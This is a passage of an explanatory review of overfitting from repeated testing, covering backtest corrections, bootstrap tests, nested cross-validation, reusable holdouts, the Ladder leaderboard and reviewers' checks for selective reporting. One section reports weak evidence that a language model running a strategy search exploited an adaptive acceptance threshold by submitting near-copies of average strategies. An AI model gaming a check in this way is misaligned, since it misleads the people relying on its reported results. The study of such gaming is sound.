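Santoni and colleagues, who work for a company that grades trading strategies, tested the deflated ratio in simulated markets. It ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without in 98.8% of comparisons, compared with 98.6% for a score that ignored the number of trials, so the correction barely helped with ranking. Its main use is to decide whether even the best strategy is good enough. The company's own score, which combines the deflated ratio with four other checks, was right in 98.9% of the simulated comparisons but had no significant relationship with later results on real market data. The researchers think few strategies in those data had any real advantage left to find.

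### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, evaluate the procedure of picking the trial with the best backtest, whereas the methods above evaluate the trial that was picked. If the procedure is sound, the trial that performs best on one part of the data should also do well on the rest. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the probability that the selected trial performs below the median of all the trials on data not used to select it.

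Their way of estimating it, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, needs the full return history of every trial:

1. Put the returns in a table with a row for each day and a column for each trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks of equal length.
3. Choose half of the blocks, and find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Find that trial's rank on the other half.
5. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks, and report the share in which the winner ranks below the median.

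There are 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks from 16, so this example uses only four blocks, each one year long. Suppose a researcher has tried four strategies. To keep the arithmetic simple, the winner is the strategy with the highest total return rather than the highest Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 7% | −5% | −4% |
| B | −5% | −2% | 8% | 6% |
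| C | 3% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| D | 1% | 0% | −1% | 2% |

There are six ways to choose two of the four years:

| Years used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank on the other two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | C | 1st |
| 1 and 4 | C | 2nd |
| 2 and 3 | B | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | C | 1st |
| 3 and 4 | B | 4th |

The winner ends up in the bottom half in three of the six cases, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 50%. If every strategy were worthless and past returns had no influence on later ones, the estimate would also average 50%, because the winner would be equally likely to land in either half.

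C is the winner over all four years, and it did well every time the procedure chose it. The 50% therefore means that choosing by two years of returns is unreliable with this set of strategies, not that C has an even chance of being worthless.

A low probability of overfitting can also mislead. The probability is zero if every strategy loses money but they always finish in the same order. Harvey and Liu raise the opposite case, in which every strategy is truly profitable. The weakest may still be significant under Harvey and Liu's own method, but it will rarely do well under a method that compares strategies with one another.

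Chalana (2017) writes in *Predicting and Preventing Overfitting of Financial Models* that investors could simply reject any strategy whose estimated probability of overfitting is above 5%. Chalana also describes how Bailey and colleagues checked their estimates in simulations with one good strategy among many worthless ones, where they could calculate the correct probability another way. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, and the largest was 9.9 points, when the method gave 24.7% instead of 14.8%.

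Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that the method breaks chronological order. In the example above, it uses years 3 and 4 to choose a strategy and then tests it on years 1 and 2. They also point out that the divisions overlap heavily, since each block appears in half of them. The 12,870 results from 16 blocks are therefore far from independent, and treating them as independent would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

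### Resampling the returns of every trial

Halbert White's Reality Check uses the same table of returns to test whether the best trial beats a benchmark, such as holding the whole market, by more than luck could explain. As Koshiyama and Firoozye outline it, the researcher first calculates each trial's average return above the benchmark and notes the highest. The researcher then builds an artificial history by drawing dates at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. All the trials must use the same drawn dates.

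For each trial, the researcher then subtracts the trial's real average from its average in the artificial history. This removes any true advantage, so only luck remains. The researcher records the largest of these differences and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest difference exceeds the winner's real average. If that happens in 130 of 1,000 histories, the p-value is 0.13, and the winner may well have been lucky.

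This technique is called the bootstrap. Its big advantage over counting trials is that it accounts for overlap automatically, so the researcher doesn't have to guess an effective number of trials. Two nearly identical strategies rise and fall together in every artificial history, so the second hardly affects the maximum. However, the researcher must keep the returns of every failed trial, and the test assumes that the real history is a fair sample of what could have happened. If returns on neighbouring days are related, the researcher should draw runs of consecutive days instead of single days.

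The Reality Check can be too strict when the list of trials includes bad ones. It assumes that every trial's true return equals the benchmark's, so even a volatile strategy that lost heavily can raise the maximum return expected from luck. Adding enough of these strategies could make a good winner look insignificant. In 2005 Peter Hansen proposed the test of superior predictive ability, which divides each trial's average by its standard error, so that volatile strategies no longer dominate, and discounts trials that did far worse than the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended the Reality Check to identify several good strategies instead of only checking the best. Their procedure removes the strategies that pass and tests the rest again.

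A machine-learning team can use the Reality Check by replacing dates with test items. For the bird models, the table would have a row for each photograph and a column for each configuration, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark would be the older model's answers to the same photographs. The test shows whether the best configuration's gain is larger than luck would produce, given how many configurations the team tried and how similar the configurations' mistakes were.

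### Counting correlated trials

Bonferroni's correction and the deflated Sharpe ratio both use the number of trials as an input. When trials overlap, this should be the effective number of independent trials, which a computer's log doesn't show.

López de Prado later proposed estimating N with a clustering algorithm. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of trials and converts it into a distance, so that trials with similar returns lie close together. The algorithm then groups nearby trials, and the number of groups serves as N. The researcher also combines the trials in each group into one portfolio and uses the variance of these portfolios' Sharpe ratios as V. These estimates can change with the algorithm and with how similar two trials must be to share a group.

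*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* suggests another method, principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of independent patterns that explain most of the returns. Gençay calculated several counts for the same automated searches of about 100 trials each. A method based on principal components gave 6 to 8, a formula based on the average correlation gave 10 to 32, and a count of distinct ideas gave 22 to 44. In the example with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, the strategy passes with up to 46 trials, so it would pass with any of these counts and fail with the logged 100 if the variance stayed the same.

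Using a reduced trial count can also correct for overlap twice. If every pair of trials is equally correlated, their Sharpe ratios are closer together, so V is already smaller. The formula for SR₀ then estimates luck correctly with the full count, and a lower count would underestimate it. But if the trials form ten groups of ten near-copies, with little in common between the groups, V stays large and the full count overestimates luck, so clustering helps.

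Another difficulty is that researchers can overlook trials even while correcting for them. Salehipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that shortlists strategies based on one period, tries them all on a later period and keeps the best. They report that the chosen strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.18 in the later period, compared with −0.10 for the strategy that performed best in the original backtest. But the algorithm used the later period to make its choice, so the 1.18 is also inflated.

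### A correction inside the search

Researchers normally apply these corrections after a search has finished, but Gençay applied the correction during the 37 language-model searches that required a strategy to beat the Sharpe ratio expected from luck (SR₀). After each trial, the program recalculated SR₀ from the number of trials so far and the variance of their Sharpe ratios. It accepted only strategies that beat both SR₀ and the best strategy so far, and it checked the winner again at the end.

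Only one of these searches ended with an accepted strategy. Its Sharpe ratio on later data was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The interval includes zero, so even this strategy may have been worthless.

A weakness of the rule is that adding an average strategy can lower the threshold, because a new trial close to the average reduces the variance more than it raises the expected maximum. After 50 trials, one more average result lowers √V by about 1% and raises M by only about 0.3%. A program that keeps submitting near-copies of an average strategy could therefore help its best strategy pass.

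To test this, Gençay inserted 30 near-copies into each of 12 recorded sequences of trials. The threshold fell by 0.18 in the median case. Setting a minimum for the variance reduced the fall to 0.05, and never letting the threshold go down prevented it. When the language model had access to the threshold, 69% of its proposals were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it didn't. There were three searches of each kind, so this difference is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit the rule.

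Applying the threshold during the search can also save money, because the search can end early. In three searches, the program stopped once the best result had not exceeded the threshold for three trials in a row. Each search ended after eight or nine trials and, like nearly all the full searches, accepted nothing.

One acceptance in 37 is surprisingly few. SR₀ is only the average Sharpe ratio that the best trial would reach by luck, and the best of 100 independent worthless strategies should beat it more than 40% of the time. The searches shared the same few sets of market data, so they aren't 37 independent tests. Even so, the threshold was probably stricter than intended, partly because it counted near-copies as full trials. Gençay also didn't include any strategy with a known real advantage, so the experiment can't show how many good strategies the rule would reject.

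### Objections to the corrections

Strict corrections reject some good strategies. Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 20 years of data. In a single test, its result has a 61% chance of being significant. If the strategy is one of 100 trials and the researcher uses Bonferroni's correction, the chance falls to 11%. Koshiyama and Firoozye warn that such methods guard against the worst case and lose much of their power to detect real effects.

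Controlling the false discovery rate recovers some of this power when many of the trials are good, and the bootstrap recovers some when the trials overlap. Neither helps much when a researcher has one modestly good strategy among 100 unrelated ones, because 20 years of data are not enough to tell it from the luckiest of the others, with or without a correction.

Another objection is that the corrections lose their meaning when the number of trials is a guess. Harvey and Liu themselves say that choosing the number takes judgement. The threshold for significance rises slowly with the number of trials, so a rough guess is good enough for very strong results, but a borderline result may be significant under one guess and not under another. Their strategy of buying shares that move little with the market would remain significant under Bonferroni's correction after almost 80 billion tests. Their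 strategy of buying cheap shares is significant with ten tests (a corrected p-value of 0.03) but not with 50 (0.14).

A researcher who is unsure how many trials were run can report the number at which the result would stop being significant. In the deflated Sharpe ratio example, that number is 47. Readers who know that the strategy has five adjustable settings, each with several plausible values, can then judge whether the researcher is likely to have run fewer than 47 trials.

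It is also unclear whose trials to count. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same data should correct for one another's tests, and whether anyone can design a strategy without already knowing how markets have behaved. A researcher who has read that cheap shares did well in the past, and then tests a single strategy based on that idea, has run one trial but benefited from many others. Harvey and Liu address this by counting the hundreds of factors that other researchers have published. The deflated Sharpe ratio normally uses only the team's own trials, so it can fail to correct for luck in the earlier results that the team relied on.

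## Can test data be protected from repeated use?

Corrections come after a search and depend on an honest count of the trials. A team can also arrange its data beforehand so that choosing the best configuration doesn't bias the score it reports. The simplest way is to keep a holdout, a part of the data that nobody uses for training or for choosing between configurations.

### Nested cross-validation

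A holdout is hard to set aside when data are scarce. A medical team with 200 patients can hardly spare 100 of them for a test. Such teams often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. The average of the five scores is a fair estimate for one configuration fixed in advance. But if the team does this for 30 configurations and reports the best average, the winner's curse inflates the score again, because the team used the same folds to pick the winner and to measure it.

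Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

1. Outer loop: cut the data into five folds and set one aside.
2. Inner loop: cut the remaining data into five new folds, cross-validate all 30 configurations on them, and pick the best.
3. Train the winner on all the remaining data and score it on the fold set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

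The inner loop may pick a different configuration each time, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning, rather than how well any single model works. To get a model to use, the team runs the inner loop once more on all the data. The five rounds take 755 training runs (5 × 5 × 30, plus one per round for the winning configuration), compared with 150 for ordinary cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Mervyn Stone described the method under another name in 1974.

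Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias that nested cross-validation removes. They simulated datasets of 40 patients, each with 6,000 random gene measurements, so no model could have a true error rate below 50%. When they tuned a standard classifier by ordinary cross-validation, the selected model's estimated error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in nearly a fifth of the simulations. The average for a second type of classifier was 41.7%.

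With nested cross-validation, the first classifier's estimated error was 54.2%, which is slightly too high. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 patients instead of 40 in each round, but the number of patients can't affect the error on random data. A likelier reason is that removing one patient from two equal groups leaves 19 in that patient's group and 20 in the other, which biases the classifier towards the larger, wrong group.

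The bias is smaller on real data but can still change which method appears best. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating the chosen settings. On 13 benchmark datasets, the shortcut made the error rate look 0.02 to 1.19 points lower than tuning afresh in every fold. On seven of the 13, this bias was larger than the gap between the best and worst of three methods. In another test, they tuned one of the three methods with a different popular shortcut and the other two properly. The first method came out significantly better, although all three were practically equal when tuned properly.

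Cory-Wright (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, found larger errors on another 13 real datasets. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the selected model's error by 12.3% for one method and 10.3% for another. With an outer loop, the estimates were 5.8% and 0.2% too high. The new procedure also selected models differently, so the outer loop may not account for all of the improvement.

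*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nested cross-validation can't repair wrong labels, an unrepresentative group of patients, or an outer split that puts the same patient on both sides. Nested cross-validation also stops working if the team looks at the outer score, changes its method and reruns everything.

### Why learning from earlier scores makes things worse

When a team fixes all its trials in advance, only luck can inflate its test scores. Using earlier scores to plan each trial also lets the team learn about the test data and build that knowledge into the next model.

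Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were decided by coin tosses. Someone submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and makes a final sheet by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, puts the final score at 55% after 100 submissions and 67% after 1,000. A direct calculation gives slightly higher scores, 57% and 71%. The best of 1,000 random sheets would score only about 55%. On new questions, the final sheet would score about 50%.

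If a team fixes k models in advance and scores them on n items, the largest error among the scores is generally on the order of √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can be on the order of √(k / n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

The second rate is a worst case, and real researchers seldom come near it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have probably tested thousands of models on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. Even so, the ImageNet replication and Roelofs and colleagues' study of Kaggle, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, both found little overfitting. However, a competitor who wants a prize might try to exploit the test, which ordinary researchers don't do.

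### The reusable holdout

Adding random noise to every score a test server returns makes the scores less accurate but can help protect the test data. According to Smith, with the right amount of noise, the worst-case error grows with the fourth root of k, the number of queries, instead of the square root. The noise hides the small differences between scores that somebody could use to reconstruct the test data.

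Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed this idea into a method called Thresholdout. The researcher can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout only through a program, which works like this:

1. The researcher submits a model, and the program calculates its score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the program returns the training score.
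3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. If a model scores 84.0% on the training set and 83.6% on the holdout, the researcher will usually get 84.0% and learn only that the model hasn't overfitted much. If it scores 90% on the training set and 84% on the holdout, the researcher might get 84.3%, and the budget shrinks.

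A researcher who rarely overfits can therefore ask a number of questions that, in theory, grows exponentially with the size of the holdout. However, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted models the method can handle grows only with the square of that size.

However, the guarantee requires a very large holdout. Suppose a researcher wants 100 answers, all within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, and allows for up to ten overfitted models. With the settings in the proof, the holdout needs at least several million items, whereas a separate test set for each of the 100 models would take about 166,000 items in total. The proof has to cover the worst possible researcher, so the method may work with much less data in ordinary use, but without the guarantee.

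### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) tackled an easier problem in *The Ladder*. A competition website doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the last published score by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Here is a run with a margin of one point:

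| Submission | Accuracy on the hidden test | Needed for a new score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | – | 80% |
| 2 | 80.9% | above 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | above 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 79.6% | above 82% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.9% | above 82% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.6% | above 82% | 83% |

The competitor sees the same result for submissions 4 and 5, although one is 2.3 points better. Someone who submits random answer sheets can't tell which scored slightly better by luck, and so gains little by combining them in a majority vote. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however the competitor chooses the k submissions.

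A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that updates the leading score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They attacked this version with random submissions on a test of 4,000 items. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance from a set of random submissions. They then reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases, but not that it would correct the ranking in a competition with serious overfitting.

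If each account has its own Ladder, competitors can get round it by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares every submission, whoever sent it, with the scores already on the board.

AI research agents seem to need very little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models on eight datasets and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

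This makes it easy to put an upper limit on the possible overfitting. If an agent submits 50 models and seven of them set a new best, there are about 14 million possible sequences of "better" and "not better" leading to the seventh. Apart from randomness unrelated to the test, the seventh winner must therefore be one of at most 14 million possible models, a list fixed before anyone looked at the validation set. The slower growth rate applies because the list is fixed, and the natural logarithm of 14 million is only about 16. With 5,000 validation items, the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh winner's is within 4.7, at 95% confidence. The 4.7-point margin is still too wide to confirm a typical benchmark improvement.

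### Fresh data

Kaggle's main protection is a separate hidden test set that decides the final ranking. In the competition that Blum and Hardt reran, this set had 8,400 photographs and the public leaderboard used 3,600. Competitors have no chance to learn from the hidden set, but the top final score is still slightly inflated because it is the best of many.

A hidden test loses this advantage once its results are released. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after its round of evaluation. Organisers can also collect a new test after submissions close, so nobody can have tuned a model on it. The new items may be harder than the old ones, as the replacement photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were, so organisers should also score older models on them.

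Replacing the test set after every trial is rarely practical. Measuring 50 models to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 test items if the models are fixed in advance, according to the formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). If each model needs its own test set, the total is about 475,000. Holding back data can also make the model worse. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque of 118 datasets in which reserving an extra set for choosing the final model harmed performance on new data.

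An option that takes fewer resources is an audit set, which a team scores only at the start and end of a project. Hu and Tang tried this with their self-rewriting models, whose reported gains were far too large when the loop used 16 questions. They scored the first instruction and a late one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

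An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, so one audit of 64 questions can't show whether a particular loop has worked. Reducing the error to two points would take about 520 questions. A small audit set is more useful for checking whether a method exaggerates its gains on average over many runs.

### Do holdouts fail in finance?

*FAQs on backtest overfitting*, by Bailey et al., says that a holdout "cannot prevent overfitting" because it doesn't control for the number of trials. This is true when a researcher reuses the holdout, as in the paper's example of 20 tests.

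The objection is wrong as a general statement about holdouts. If a researcher tries 10,000 strategies on old data, picks one, and tests only that one on the holdout, a worthless strategy still has just a 5% chance of passing, because none of the earlier trials used the holdout. The researcher has to count only the strategies tested on the holdout, which is much easier than counting every backtest.

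A more serious problem in finance is the shortage of data. If a researcher holds back two years, the Sharpe ratio over those years has a standard error of 0.71, and a strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.16 to pass at the 5% level. A good strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would pass only 17% of the time. Holding back more years leaves fewer for finding the strategy. The researcher also remembers the crashes and booms in the held-back years, so those years have already influenced the choice of strategy before the test.

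A holdout limits inflation only if somebody counts every use of it. A competition server can count submissions, but nobody counts how often a team looks at a test file on its own computer. Even an honest count for one project can miss earlier uses, because a team whose model fails on the holdout can abandon the project, start another and publish the one that passes. The team can then truthfully report using the holdout once. Giving each project a new holdout doesn't help, since one in 20 worthless projects will still pass. Readers can't tell how many failed unless those projects left a public record, such as a preregistration.

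## What signs of selective reporting can a reviewer find in a paper?

A reviewer can't see abandoned projects, but selection within a published project may leave traces in the paper, its appendix or its code. Each trace can also have an innocent explanation, so it justifies a question but doesn't prove selective reporting. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns against automatically ranking or rejecting papers based on signs of quality, partly because authors will then focus on producing those signs.

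A reviewer can start with the main table and note the size of the gain, then look up how the authors tuned each method. The next step is to compare the tables with one another and with earlier papers, and to open the code if there is any. The reviewer can then do two short calculations and list questions for the authors.

Suppose the bird-recognition team submits a paper. On 1,000 test photographs, its new method names 81.0% of the birds correctly and an older method 80.0%.

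### Tuning budgets and weak baselines

The tuning budget is the number of configurations a team tried for each method, or the computing time it used on them. The reviewer should check whether the paper reports this budget and the range of values tried for each hyperparameter. If the bird team tried 50 configurations of its own method and one of the older method, the extra tuning could explain the whole gain. A team that selected heavily may prefer not to report the budget, but a team may also omit it because it ran short of space, or because it used its usual settings and kept no count.

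Unequal tuning has misled research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 of them with fair tuning and found that most of the claimed advantages over AdamW, the usual baseline, disappeared. Even the best alternatives trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

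*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a team should tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate, its decay schedule and the batch size. A reviewer can compare this list with the appendix of the paper under review for signs that the baseline was poorly tuned. *Navigating LLM Valley* also warns of the opposite mistake, in which a team makes a new optimizer look worse than it is by copying AdamW's settings to it.

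Even when every method gets the same tuning budget, the winner can depend on the size of that budget, because some methods benefit more from tuning than others. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) found that the Muon optimizer gained much more from separate tuning for each task than NAdamW did. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training algorithms, recommends that papers on new algorithms state which hyperparameter values to search and how to search them, ideally for budgets of different sizes.

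The reviewer should also look up each baseline's score in the paper that introduced it, for the same dataset, split and metric. If the older bird method scored 82.3% in its original paper, the new method's 81.0% is not an improvement. A team can end up with a weak baseline by tuning it and stopping while it still scores below the new method, or by trying several baselines and keeping the one the new method beats.

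There are at least two innocent explanations. The team may have trained both methods with smaller images or for less time to save money. Or the published 82.3% may be the best of many runs, in which case a single rerun will usually score lower.

Speed comparisons need extra care because they depend on the machine and the baseline. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), the same configuration made a task run 1.17 times as fast on one machine but only 1.005 times as fast on another of the same model, so a baseline's published time may not hold on another machine. The choice of baseline mattered even more. One program ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive version the search started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the first would badly mislead readers.

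### The test set and the missing benchmarks

Next, the reviewer should check how the team picked its final configuration. Reporting the "best epoch" (one pass through the training data) without mentioning a validation set is a bad sign, because a team that chose by test score would have no validation set to describe. Comparing 20 settings by their test scores is also a bad sign. But the authors may have used a validation set and forgotten to mention it, or compared the 20 settings after fixing the final configuration, to show how much each part of the method contributes.

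Poor descriptions are so common that this sign alone doesn't prove selective reporting. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain faults. They found no test on separate data in 24 of them and couldn't tell whether there was one in another seven.

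In many fields, most papers report results on the same set of benchmarks. A reviewer can compare a paper's datasets with those in the papers on its baselines, and can also compare the tables within the paper. If the main table covers eight datasets and a later table only three, the method may have done badly on the other five. The authors may also have saved computing time on a secondary experiment, lacked a licence for a dataset, or left out an old one because it contains too many errors. Some fields have hardly any standard set of benchmarks. The papers in the audit by Destefanis and colleagues used from one to 365 datasets and from one to nine metrics.

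A reviewer who obtains the missing results can calculate how likely the paper's selection of datasets was to arise by chance. Suppose the suite has ten datasets, the paper covers six, and the new method wins on all six but loses on the other four. There are 210 ways to choose six datasets from ten, and only one contains all six wins. A team that chose without regard to the results would therefore have had a 1 in 210 chance of picking it. This is strong evidence of selection, unless the reason for leaving out the four datasets also explains the losses. For example, they might contain very large photographs that the team lacked the computing power to train on properly.

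### Settings, seeds and error bars

The appendix often lists the settings for each dataset. If the learning rate is 0.001 for birds and 0.0003 for flowers, the team may have tuned on each test set separately, but it may equally have tuned on each validation set, which is legitimate. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* found that the best ranges of learning rates for different tasks often don't overlap, so using one value everywhere could harm a team's own method. The reviewer needs to know which data the team used to choose the values.

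Random seeds that differ by dataset are more suspicious than learning rates that do. A learning rate can suit one dataset better than another for a reason, but nobody can explain in advance why seed 7 should work better for birds and seed 1234 for flowers. The most likely innocent explanation is that different people wrote the scripts for the two datasets.

When a paper gives one score per method, that score may be the best of several runs, or the team may have run each method only once because training was expensive. Missing error bars are too common to be strong evidence of selective reporting in a particular paper. Destefanis and colleagues checked whether the papers in their sample showed how much results varied, and only 32 of the 83 to which the question applied did.

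Undefined error bars can be nearly as unhelpful. Suppose the bird team runs its new method five times and reports "81.0 ± 0.8". If 0.8 is the standard deviation of the five runs, the standard error of their average is 0.36. If it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is about 0.41. It could also be the standard error itself. The gain of 1.0 point is therefore 2.8, 2.4 or 1.25 standard errors, before allowing for the older method's own error. Authors can leave out the definition to make a result look stronger, but many just forget to include it. And since all five runs use the same 1,000 photographs, their spread doesn't show how much the score depends on which photographs are in the test.

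The reviewer should also count the significance tests. Of the 46 papers in the audit that used them, 28 corrected for running more than one. The median number of tests was 24, and a false positive is likely with that many uncorrected tests.

### Earlier versions and the code

Preprint servers usually keep every version of a paper, so a reviewer can check whether later versions dropped a dataset, changed the metric or replaced a baseline. Authors might make such a change because a result was disappointing, but they might also have fixed a bug or followed earlier reviewers' advice, in which case they can usually say what changed and why.

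The most useful file in the code is the configuration file, which holds the settings for a run. The paper may list 100 epochs for every method while the file sets 300 for the new one. The code may also contain settings for datasets that the paper never mentions, or a long list of seeds. But researchers often tidy or extend their code after publication, so the file may belong to a later project.

Reviewers often have no code to check. Only 19 of the 101 papers in the audit linked to code, and 24 of the 67 papers that contained links had at least one broken link. Other signs, such as scores that cluster just above a published record, are visible only when someone compares many papers.

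### How many lucky trials would explain the gain?

A reviewer who doesn't know how many trials the team ran can calculate how many equally good trials would be expected to produce the reported gain by luck. This break-even number depends only on the gain and its standard error.

Suppose only the new method was right on 37 of the 1,000 photographs, and only the older one was right on 27. The gain is (37 − 27)/1,000, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of about √(37 + 27)/1,000, or 0.8 points. The gain is therefore 1.25 standard errors.

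The largest of six independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the centre. If the team had tried six variants, all exactly as good as the older method, and reported the best, it should have expected to show a gain of about 1.0 point. The break-even number is therefore six. For other gains, it is roughly as follows:

| Gain divided by its standard error | Break-even number of trials |
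|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 98 |
| 3.0 | 440 |

The reviewer then compares this number with the number of trials the team could plausibly have run. Three learning rates with two seeds each make six trials, so the bird team's gain is weak evidence if the team chose its result by test score. A gain of three standard errors is much more trustworthy if a team tuned its method by hand, but less so if it used an automated search, which can run 440 trials overnight.

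With six worthless variants, the best shows a gain of at least 1.0 point about 49% of the time. The chance is 11% with one variant and 89% with 20. The break-even number of six is not a probability, and it doesn't mean that the team ran six trials.

The calculation assumes that the team chose a variant by its score on the same test set. If the team chose on a validation set and used the test set once, the break-even number is irrelevant. The calculation also assumes that all the variants are equally good. If they differ in quality, part of the gain may be real.

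The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If half of the error variance comes from the older method's score, which every comparison shares, the gains have a correlation of 0.5 and the break-even number rises from six trials to 16. With a correlation of 0.75, it rises to 98. Understating the standard error makes the break-even number too high. If the standard error of 0.8 leaves out the variation between training runs and the correct figure is 1.0, the number falls from six to four.

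### Scores that cannot come from the stated test

Some misreported scores are arithmetically impossible. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, such as patients with a disease, that a model finds. If a test set contains 100 positive cases, sensitivity can be 0.850 or 0.860 but not 0.853, because a model can't find 85.3 cases.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, extended this idea to 20 common scores. Their method goes through every possible number of correctly identified positive cases and calculates which numbers of correctly identified negative cases would produce the printed scores after rounding. If no pair of whole numbers fits all the scores, they can't have come from the test described in the paper under review, so no significance level is needed.

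Kovács and Fazekas (2023) describe *mlscorecheck*, free software that tests whether a paper's reported scores are consistent with each other. In their example, a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894 on 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. A model that classifies 81 positives and 850 negatives correctly would produce all three scores. An accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, since 932 correct answers out of 1,100 give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482.

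Reviewers can check in their heads whether a paper's reported accuracy is higher than both its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of negative cases that the model gets right). This is impossible, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Fazekas and Kovács found such an accuracy in a highly cited paper on skin lesions.

The reviewer has to know how the authors averaged their scores. Suppose they used five-fold cross-validation, with 19, 21, 20, 20 and 20 positive cases in the folds, and the model found 19, 15, 17, 17 and 17 of them. It found 85 of 100 in total, a sensitivity of 0.85, but the average of the five sensitivities is 0.853. That average is correct, although a single test set with 100 positive cases could not produce a sensitivity of 0.853.

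Fazekas and Kovács also describe their earlier audit of 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph shows a disc in a rectangular frame. Some researchers scored only the pixels in the disc, while others also scored those outside it. The outside pixels make up about 30% of the total and are easy to get right, so a model with an accuracy of 94.0% inside the disc and 100% outside it would score 95.8% on the whole frame. About 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting. (Destefanis and colleagues describe this as 30% of the papers, but the original figure refers to scores.) Each of the other scores fitted only one of the two, so the papers had been ranking methods by numbers that weren't comparable.

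Such errors also occur outside medicine. Destefanis and colleagues mention an earlier audit that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software faults.

Consistency tests can detect misreported numbers but not selective reporting. If a team trained 50 models and reported only the best, which got 810 of 1,000 answers right, the reported accuracy of 81.0% would pass every arithmetic check. An impossible score doesn't prove bad intent, because a typo can produce one.

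However, the test can sometimes reveal leakage. One study claimed nearly perfect prediction of premature births from 300 recordings, 38 of them positive. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of distributing the positive and negative recordings over five folds, and none could have produced the study's scores. The scores did fit a test set that included artificial positive recordings generated from the real ones.

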